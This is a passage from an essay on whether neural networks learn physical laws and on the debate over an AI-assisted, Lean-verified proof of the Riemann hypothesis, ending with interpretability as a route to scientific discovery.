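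Researchers must propose a world model before they can run the test. A low score shows that the network does not generalize from data according to Newton's laws, but not how it generalizes instead.

### Good orbits, bad forces

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of positions from solar systems with one to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens, for a total of 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On held-out systems, its $R^2$, a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9999. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that from repeating the last position.

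They then ran the probe with 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

A more direct test used the gravitational force, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. The researchers fine-tuned the network on the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the force at the other points poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data, on each of five samples of its predictions. Each sample produced a different formula. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. When the researchers replaced the network with a simple method that looks up the two most similar known states,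 the same search found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. The comparison shows that the search can find the law when the predictions follow it. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no simple formula, the search will probably return a different formula for each sample. So the result is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence that it contains several other laws.

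### Squares, board games and chatbots

The row of squares should be far easier to learn than gravity. Five types of network all learned to make only legal moves on it, but their probe scores fell as the row grew from two squares to five. On five squares, the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

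In the board game Othello, players place discs and flip their opponent's. The transformer almost always proposed a legal move, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.62, no better than a transformer with no Othello training, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. Vafa and colleagues partly explained this by finding that the trained networks tended to treat two different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When they fine-tuned another type of network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves. Training had rewarded only predicting moves, and the networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as this required.

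A network with a low score can still have learned something useful in training. The researchers also fine-tuned the networks to identify which player had more discs on the board. The transformer trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Networks with better probe scores generally did better on such tasks, but the probe missed something useful that the transformer had learned.

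Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general-purpose language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five simulated systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at ten of those positions, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting a sun but not that the numbers were forces. Because the masses are fixed within a system, a model that guessed an inverse-square law would only have to work out one constant per system. Most of the predictions were poor. Such models can recite Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made mistakes over hundreds of calculations. Five systems are too few to support a strong conclusion, and the result may not hold for newer models.

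A better test of language models might stop them from reciting physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one. The model receives 12 observations from a world where a steady push produces a steady speed, so $F = mv$ replaces $F = ma$. It must infer as few rules as possible, without using words such as "mass", "velocity" or "Newton".

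### Does the probe damage the model?

A bad result after fine-tuning could mean that the fine-tuning destroyed something the network had learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this happened in the orbit experiment. When they repeated it, fine-tuning strongly altered the activations in the network's deeper layers. The network stopped relying on quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance, and used constants such as mass instead.

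They instead leave the model's weights unchanged and fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to the physical quantity of interest. These probes reportedly reached correlations above 0.90 on simulated fluids and orbits unlike the training data, whereas fine-tuning could lower the correlation to about 0.05. They used this method to recover the inverse-square pattern of gravity.

This weakens the claim that the network had learned nothing about forces. It gives less support to the claim that the network had learned Newton's law in a usable form, since the network still failed to apply what it had learned to a closely related task. A linear probe also cannot show which quantities the network uses, since many may be readable from the same activations, as Vafa and colleagues point out.

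### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accepted that the transformer had failed, asked what it was missing, and added three inductive biases.

Spatial smoothness means that a network represents nearby positions similarly. Vafa and colleagues' network used 7,000 bins for position, each starting as its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions began as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the network's token representations, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurry clouds. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly compute distances, let alone forces that depend on them, so Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

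That made the forecasts unstable. Small errors now accumulated as the network built each forecast on the last, and the predicted planets crashed into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct its errors.

The remaining bias, temporal locality, limits how many past positions the network can see. In Newton's mechanics two are enough if the time step $\Delta t$ is short:

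$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2, \qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}.$$

The terms $2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1}$ continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The term with the acceleration $\vec a_t$ bends the path towards the star.

Liu and colleagues trained networks that saw between 2 and 100 positions and used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity:

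| Positions visible | Fit for forces ($R^2$) | Fit for the ellipse's shape ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the network with the short view Newtonian, because it seems to compute forces, and the one with the long view Keplerian, because it seems to fit an ellipse. The table also shows that linear probes can recover the forces fairly well even from the Keplerian network, so finding forces in a network this way does not show that it uses them to predict motion, as Newton's method does.

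These biases may have given away part of the answer, although the conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says they "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is fair for smoothness and stability, which would suit many other kinds of data just as well. It is harder to defend for the limit of two positions. This limit contains nothing about gravity or inverse squares, but it builds in the idea that a law of motion should explain acceleration rather than speed, which was a large part of Newton's achievement. The equation above also suggests that a network given only two positions almost has to compute something close to the force to forecast well, because the force is the only term it cannot get by continuing a straight line.

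Networks given a longer stretch of the orbit made better long-range forecasts, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Someone who did not know Newton's laws and picked the most accurate network would therefore have picked the Keplerian one, rather than one limited to a shorter stretch.

A defender can reply that physicists also bring assumptions to their data, and that locality in time holds for so much of physics that it is reasonable to build in. I would accept this argument for a network meant to find new laws of motion, though I have one reservation about these results.

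The star had the same mass in every simulation, so the Newtonian network never had to predict what would happen if the star were heavier, which requires Newton's laws rather than Kepler's.

Later work on the same kind of data builds in more physics. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the tokens but also trained the network to output the planet's angular momentum, whose conservation explains Kepler's law of equal areas. Over 128 forecast steps, the mean squared error fell from 1.08 to 0.14 (in squared Earth–Sun distances). A different addition, which computes how the bodies move relative to each other, lowered the error of a comparable network from 0.20 to 0.06, but made its forecasts conserve angular momentum less well. After fine-tuning on a few examples, the best of nine versions at predicting the direction of the force reached an average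 agreement of 0.54, where 1 is perfect and the plain network scored 0.34. So even when researchers supply some of the physics, better forecasts do not necessarily come with better conservation of angular momentum or more accurate forces.

### Tables from 316 equations

*Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) covers more physics than orbits, using tables of numbers generated from 316 physical equations. A tabular foundation model takes the known rows of a table as input and predicts the missing entries, much as a language model predicts text, without further training for each new table. The researchers compared four such models with six conventional methods, and the tabular models generally predicted best, even after the conventional methods were tuned. The researchers found no sign that the models had been trained on the equations, though their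 check could have missed a small advantage from such training.

The models did much worse at continuing a pattern. Tenachi and colleagues gave them 200 exact measurements of an oscillation that gradually dies away. All four models reproduced the wave within the range of the data, but their predictions flattened out within about half a period beyond that range.

The researchers also checked whether the models used physical units, which restrict the form a law can take. If a pendulum's period depends only on its length $\ell$, its mass and the strength of gravity $g$, the period must be a constant times $\sqrt{\ell/g}$, because no other combination of the three has units of time. A model that used this constraint would make smaller errors on problems where the units allow fewer possible laws. Instead, the errors mostly varied with the number of columns in the table. One model, TabPFN-3, had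 its largest lead on the 26 equations that units determine up to a constant, but these are all simple power laws and probably easy for that reason. The test is somewhat harsh because the models receive numbers without unit labels, and a physicist with the same table could not use units either.

A third sign was that the two TabPFN models remained too uncertain. When data follow an exact law, a model should become more confident as its errors shrink, but these models' 80% intervals came to contain nearly 100% of the true values, as if some noise always remained. Tenachi and colleagues conclude that the models interpolate physics well but do not yet work as physical models. Their conclusion covers four models that had never trained on physical laws, and such training might change it.

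### Inside an oscillator network

A network's failure to continue a wave does not reveal how it predicts where it succeeds. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, examined this with 25 small transformers that predict the motion of a mass on a spring. If the spring has no friction and oscillates at frequency $\omega$, the position $x$ and velocity $v$ after a time $\Delta t$ are exactly

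$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\omega\Delta t & \tfrac{1}{\omega}\sin\omega\Delta t \\ -\omega\sin\omega\Delta t & \cos\omega\Delta t \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}.$$

A network could infer this matrix, known as a matrix exponential, from the earlier motion and apply it at each step. It could also use one of two standard approximations, which involve different matrices. The researchers proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a given method:

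1. One can read the method's intermediate quantity, here the matrix, off the network's activations.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also predict better.
3. The quantity accounts for most of the variation in some of the activations.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method implies.

The first two criteria are only correlations, and a network could meet them by accident. The fourth is the strongest because it is an experiment. The matrix exponential did best on all four. When the researchers replaced activations with ones reconstructed from the matrix alone, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing, compared with 11 for either approximation. When they changed the time step inside the matrix, the predictions shifted as if the step itself had changed.

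This is better evidence than a linear probe alone, but it comes from a narrow range of cases. The networks had at most five layers and were given only exact data. With friction added, the matrix accounted for at most 16% of the variation in the activations, down from 78%, and the researchers caution against generalising. Also, a network that can apply the right matrix has learned to solve the equation of motion, which is not quite the same as learning the law that the spring's force grows with its displacement.

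### Three levels of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, think it is a mistake to seek a single verdict on whether networks understand. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, which is close to the unification view of explanation. They distinguish three levels of understanding by the kind of structure inside the model.

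Conceptual understanding means having features that connect the many appearances of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, has a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, and its strongest responses are only to that bridge. The feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the bridge.

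State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts and tracking them as they change. The main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small language model that learned the game from lists of moves without seeing a board. Researchers could use linear probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations once they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When they altered this internal representation of the board, the model predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

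Principled understanding means having a compact circuit that replaces many separate facts. One small transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers who took it apart found that it treats numbers as angles. With $w = 2\pi k/113$ for a whole number $k$, it uses

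$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the matching formula for the sine to add the angles of $a$ and $b$. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is correct. It does this for five values of $k$ at once, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

The Othello-GPT result and Vafa and colleagues' finding that Othello networks have little inductive bias towards the board can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A network may track the board to choose moves but not rely on it when fine-tuned for another task, or fine-tuning may damage the network's representation of the board. If understanding includes the ability to handle new kinds of question, the Othello-GPT result is not enough to establish it.

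### Is a circuit enough?

A sceptic can say that finding the board inside a network doesn't show that the network represents it. Beckmann and Queloz consider a climate model. An expert could pick out jet streams in its numbers, but nobody would say the model understands jet streams. They answer that Othello-GPT's board is easy to read, that its layout partly mirrors the real board, and that changing it changes the model's moves. The last point is the most convincing. They acknowledge that the probing method may have produced some of the resemblance in layout.

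The addition circuit faces a different objection. It clearly contains and uses a general rule, but so does a pocket calculator. De Regt and Dieks's criterion for intelligibility requires seeing consequences without exact calculation, and this circuit only calculates exactly. Someone who understands modular addition could switch the modulus from 113 to 114 at once, whereas the network would need new training. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding "crystallized" because the circuit no longer adapts once training ends. They still count it as understanding because the circuit unifies many facts, rests on true geometry and handles sums that were not in its training data.

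A calculator does all of that too. The main difference is that engineers gave the calculator its rule, while the network learned its own by compressing examples. That is a good reason to call training a form of discovery, but it is less clear why the finished circuit would understand more than a calculator with the same wiring. The answer depends on whether understanding means having the right internal structure or being able to do certain things with it, and examining the circuit cannot settle that.

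Larger models raise a more practical difficulty because, as Beckmann and Queloz describe them, they are a "motley mix" of memorised answers, shortcuts and general circuits that all run at the same time. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining one pathway that estimates the sum with others that work out its last digit.

Researchers studying how models solve logic puzzles found a circuit that correctly tracks whether a conclusion follows, but mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements sound can override it. A model may therefore contain the right rule and still produce an answer by a different mechanism, and correct answers alone are not enough to tell which mechanism produced them.

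## Machine-checked proofs that nobody yet understands

A network's correct forecast of an orbit does not show how the network made it or whether the next one will be right. In mathematics, a model can supply a proof with its answer, and a computer can check that proof without any information about how the model found it. A proof that passes the check removes nearly all doubt that the answer is right. People may still be unable to follow the proof, and mathematicians have been in roughly this position with the Riemann hypothesis since November 2026.

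### What the theorem says

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which starts from the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right runs over the prime numbers, so the function contains information about how they are spread out. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers $s$ for which the sum has no value, and ask where the function equals zero. It is easy to show that −2, −4, −6 and so on are zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the other zeros have real part ½.

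As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. If $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$ and $\mathrm{Li}(x)$ is the standard estimate of it, the hypothesis is equivalent to

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$$

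for some constant $C$ and all $x \ge 2$. Below a trillion, for instance, there are 37,607,912,018 primes, and the estimate is too high by only about 38,000. Computers can confirm such figures one at a time, but only a proof covers every $x$.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, where each number is four more than the last. Alpöge published no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in a programming language called Lean.

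### What the computers checked

Lean is a language for writing mathematics with every definition and inference made explicit. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, which a textbook might call obvious, an author has to define "$a$ is even" as "some whole number $m$ satisfies $a = 2m$". The author then takes such numbers $m$ and $n$ for $a$ and $b$, gives $m+n$ as the number for $a+b$, and cites the rule that $2m+2n = 2(m+n)$. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Authors can build on Mathlib, a shared library of theorems the kernel has already checked. The kernel checks deep and trivial theorems in the same way, and the result doesn't depend on why anyone would take a given step.

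The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified four points in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same raw proof file.
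3. The code proves that statement and not some altered version. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools matched it to the theorem that Alpöge's code proves.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in other programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

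According to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the list follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also checked the theorems about L-functions himself. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that an independent kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations the theorems depend on and found no errors, and that the theorems assume nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

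Humans need to judge only whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because a program cannot check that. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the formulas clause by clause. The formulas about L-functions came with the release rather than from Mathlib, and they cover zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Some L-functions also have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0, and a version of the statement that included them would be false. But the formulas take up only about twenty lines, and any number theorist can read them.

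So Alpöge and Claude have proved the theorem, and the remaining dispute is about what a proof is for. None of the four points explains why the zeros lie on the line. The Lean and Mathlib communities leave that explanation to others, and end their statement by looking forward to work that explains the new ideas.

### How long the proof is

Alpöge's announcement put the written version at more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called that figure a joke, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He had made the proof long on purpose, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 adds that he had expected mathematicians to see the humour (*黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤*, 2026).

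Landymore says the true length is 60,000 pages but gives no source. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, estimates that a later, shorter version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, but does so by scaling down the joke figure of 250,000 pages in proportion to the lines of code. The line count is more reliable. A script behind *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counted 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, which matches the independent checks.

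Much of that was unnecessary. A volunteer project found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, including much established mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean. When the volunteers deleted everything that the final theorems did not use, the code shrank by at most 8%, and the result never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. Both prove the same five theorems as the original, and six kernels have accepted the compact edition.

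The edition meant for human readers is about four times as long as the one meant to be short. The shortest version isn't necessarily the one people can reason with, as with the compressed table of the oracle's predictions.

### First attempts to explain it

Alpöge did outline the strategy. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him calling the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov worked on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that replaces whole numbers with polynomials, where the problem reduces to counting points. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it vanishes $m$ times at every point you want to count, there are at most $d/m$ such points.

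You can check whether a polynomial vanishes several times at a point by differentiating it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge says he steered the work towards a simpler setting that suggested a substitute. The substitute is a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each link in the chain imitates multiplicity. For a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to $X$, Claude suggested a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$. A number theorist can learn something from this, but would still be far from understanding why the chain gives the required bound.

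Rubinstein has tried to fill in the rest for the zeta function in a working guide, written with the help of three AI systems. Two days after the release, it had reached 265 pages. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but proves none of them outright, and it explicitly takes some inputs from the Lean code. A reader can therefore follow the end of the argument but has to trust the machine for much of what comes before.

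The treemap draws each of the 175,187 files as a rectangle and can highlight where the steps of Alpöge's timeline seem to occur. One GitHub user identified those locations by searching the code, reading parts of it, and matching names in it to the timeline. The map also assigns each file to a field of mathematics, but its automatic classifier agrees with a language model's reading only about half the time. Even a perfect map would show where a topic appears without showing how the argument uses it, a limit shared by probing a neural network.

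A readable account also needs checking against the proof it is supposed to explain. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined an earlier AI result, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. The solution came with a written proof and a Lean proof, and they found that the two did not correspond. A reader who understood the written proof would not have understood the argument that the computer had verified. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who writes one now could run into it.

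Meanwhile, people have started explaining the proof to each other in person. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk on it in a packed lecture theatre in Cambridge.

### Is something missing from the proof?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think so. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians value a proof because it gives them a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it.
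2. A proof can do this only if people can understand it and share its ideas.
3. Nobody can understand or share the ideas in AI's Riemann proof.
4. So it lacks what mathematicians want from a proof.

They propose to define a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight.

The claim that justification requires intelligibility is probably the weakest part of De Toffoli and Duede's argument. They point out that a machine can check a formal proof without anyone understanding it, and that many people see formal proofs as the ideal because ordinary ones contain gaps and small mistakes. Anyone with a 12-core computer can rebuild the compact edition in an hour or two, so nobody has to take Alpöge's word for it. Readers still have to trust the checking software, but readers of ordinary proofs also take a good deal on trust. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods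 and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages and that referees don't always check them line by line. Referees often rely on a proof's "smell", an experienced reader's impression of whether the argument is sound.

The best-known precedent is the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s. They showed that any smallest map needing five colours would have to contain one of a long list of arrangements of regions, and a computer then ruled out the arrangements one by one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) reports that mathematicians debated whether this proved the theorem or merely showed it to be true. They came to accept it partly because people had designed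 the strategy and could understand both it and the program.

This history counts against the idea that people must be able to follow a whole proof, since no human could survey all those cases. But it also suggests that some human understanding helped settle the matter. People understand the Riemann proof less well, because the unread part seems to contain many of its main ideas, whereas the unread part of the four-colour proof was a long series of similar cases.

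Alpöge's outline and Rubinstein's guide show that people understand at least some of the proof. Its intelligibility is a matter of degree and has been changing from week to week.

People can also follow a proof without getting insight from it. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps that had been open for over a century, by finding a counterexample. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, observes that the counterexample is easy to verify by hand but that it is much harder to see where it came from. The disproof is intelligible and shareable, but people still wonder why the conjecture fails. De Toffoli and Duede's definition combines intelligibility, shareability and insight, and if insight is the standard, plenty of proofs by humans would presumably fail it too. Their argument does support the more modest conclusion that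 the Riemann proof does not yet give mathematicians most of what they hoped to learn from one.

A defender of the proof can accept this and reply that we now know the theorem is true, and understanding can come later. Knowing that it is true is very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it never makes a mistake if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. The new proof removes that condition without anyone having to understand the proof. The 99.6% reduction in length within five days is also a good sign, though the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, cited by Torres, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

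But understanding need not follow. Weinreich notes that mathematicians value hard problems such as the Riemann hypothesis partly because they motivate so much research, and solving one removes some of that motivation. He also thinks people come to understand an argument by writing it up themselves, so if Claude writes the explanation too, readers may learn less from reading it than an author would have learned by writing it.

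### From a solution to a place in the textbooks

De Toffoli and Duede judge one proof as it stands, while the mathematician Terence Tao treats the proof as an early stage of a longer process. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an August essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) starts with a simple goal for problem solving and keeps finding that it is not enough.

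The goal of solving as many open problems as possible has to include verification and clear exposition. Without verification, it invites wrong solutions, like the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that Tao says mathematicians get by email. Even if every solution is verified, an AI system could settle a famous problem with a proof that nobody can explain. Tao thought in August that this might happen soon, and it happened three months later.

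Tao thinks exposition can be too smooth. Human authors tend to leave signs of what they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which show readers where to slow down. A polished AI text can make hard and routine steps look equally easy. As a student, Tao learned how Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his difficult papers. So he thinks other mathematicians must digest a result, accept it and use it in their own work, which authors and their tools can encourage but cannot do for them.

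In the last stage, the result enters the standard theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to related results and find, as Tao puts it, "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. It also benefits AI, since models learn from the theories that earlier mathematicians organised this way.

This view draws on a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who measured mathematicians' success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly" (as quoted by Tao), rather than by a quota of theorems and proofs. Klowden and Tao say a proof should therefore show which parts contribute most to the result and which are new or routine, so that readers can judge how the method might extend to other problems. They add that a proof with a clear strategy is more likely to survive a local mistake.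 That matters little once a computer has checked every step, but mathematicians still need to understand the role of each part if they want to use the method elsewhere.

Counting solved problems used to work reasonably well as a measure because progress towards one of these goals usually brought progress towards the rest. Tao expects AI to bring progress towards some of the goals without the others, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. On the day of the Riemann announcement, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". A result about fluid flow, which had a human-readable proof, came first, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

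The later stages take a lot of work, and mathematicians disagree about who should do it. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that whoever proves the theorem should do it, and should at least explain which steps are new and which are well known. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument better and write it up properly. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, would instead give a good "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that mathematicians have given new proofs.

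Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, doubts that digesting machine proofs will ever carry much prestige. When Tao posted a digestion of the Jacobian counterexample, he disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The comparison is fair to someone who only forwards text, but a mathematician who can then answer new questions about the counterexample has learned something, whoever wrote the first explanation. Weinreich's own proposal allows for this, since he would let people claim co-ownership of a result if they show that they understand it as well as an author would.

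### Recording results as verified or understood

Heidari and Mohseni propose that the scientific record distinguish between findings that are verified and findings that are also understood. They call a finding verified if it has passed correctness checks that the community accepts, such as replication or formal verification. It is also understood if members of the community can explain, defend and contest it. They think the community should also be able to reproduce an argument without the machine and extend its methods. By this standard, a mathematician who checks a formal proof line by line may learn that the theorem holds without learning why.

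They propose four rules. A paper that reports an AI-found result should state whether any human can explain why it holds. Anyone who relies on such a result in an argument should state this too, so a paper that treats Miller's test as error-free would carry a note about the Riemann proof until someone can explain that proof. Institutions should fund and credit the work of explaining verified findings. That work should begin with findings that would do serious harm if they failed, those that many others depend on, and those that matter for human goals.

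One objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner, people might die because researchers insisted on understanding each step. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their labels only restrict what counts as understood, so doctors could still use a treatment that nobody can explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and a treatment that succeeds in trials could likewise go into use with the label "verified". In an emergency they would even let researchers hand the investigation itself to AI, if the people affected or their representatives decide on this democratically and openly. They admit that explaining results that already work would still take money and time away from finding new ones.

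Understanding the Riemann proof would mainly take number theorists' time. Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding lets a community detect and correct errors in the systems it relies on. This is a strong reason to seek understanding in medicine, where a drug that worked in trials can fail in other patients, but a much weaker one for a theorem that several independent kernels have verified. The better reasons in mathematics are that the proof's new methods may solve other problems and that people want to know why the theorem is true.

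Another objection is that scientists have always relied on experts whose work they could not follow themselves. Heidari and Mohseni answer that in those cases some member of the community understands the work, and others can question that person and hold them to account. When nobody understands an AI's result, there is no such person. One might respond that people can question an AI too, much as Rubinstein used three of them to write his guide. Heidari and Mohseni can accept this, since they count understanding that people gain with AI's help as genuine. Their own paper discloses that Claude drafted the section on verified and understood findings from Mohseni's outline. They care whether people can afterwards defend the claims without the machine.

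A yes-or-no label may still be too coarse. Heidari and Mohseni agree that understanding comes in degrees, but a label on a paper about the Riemann proof could show only whether anyone can explain it. In late November, people could explain the final deduction from the main inequality and, in part, the strategy, but not most of the thirteen hypotheses in between. A record of which parts people can explain would be more accurate and would also show mathematicians where to start reading.

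## How a model's internals can teach scientists about the world

A network that predicts protein sequences or fluid flows has weights and activations but no explanation of its predictions, so scientists who want to learn from it have to work out what it has learned. Many now use interpretability methods to do this. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay about brain research, calls the situation ironic: "We now need scientific models of our scientific models."

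### Three roles for a machine

Krenn and colleagues collected accounts from dozens of scientists about how computers had helped them understand something new. From these accounts and the literature, they identified three roles that computers can play in scientific understanding.

A machine can act as a "computational microscope" that gives scientists information they can't yet get from experiments. For example, one team simulated the molecules of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 and discovered new functions of the sugar chains on its spike protein, which differ between the spike's open and closed shapes. The discovery changed how biologists saw such sugars, and they could use the idea without running the full simulation again.

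Scientists can also get ideas from a machine. Researchers used a computer to search for stable crystals of ammonia at high pressure. They expected densely packed NH₃ molecules but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They explained this as spontaneous ionization, in which molecules split into charged parts, as they commonly do in acids and bases. Chemists now apply the same principle to other matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

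In both cases people turned the machine's output into understanding. In the remaining role that Krenn and colleagues describe, the machine itself understands, meaning that it generalises an idea and applies it to new phenomena by itself. They found no example in 2022. They also didn't want to count machines that rediscover known laws, because the builders know what they are looking for and may build in hints without noticing.

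People wrote the physics into the coronavirus simulation, but a trained network learns regularities from its data. Scientists therefore need a longer argument to learn about the world from a network.

### From the model to the world

The argument has four steps:

1. Find a structure in the model, such as a feature, a circuit or a set of inputs that matter.
2. Show that the model uses this structure, for instance by changing it and observing the output.
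3. State a hypothesis about the world that does not mention the model.
4. Test the hypothesis on evidence that is independent of the model.

Suppose researchers found that GenSLM, the model behind enzyme 230, links two distant positions in the TrpB gene. They could suppress the link and see whether the model's predictions for those positions change. They might then hypothesize that the two amino acids encoded there touch in the folded enzyme, and a laboratory could test this by determining the structure or swapping both amino acids.

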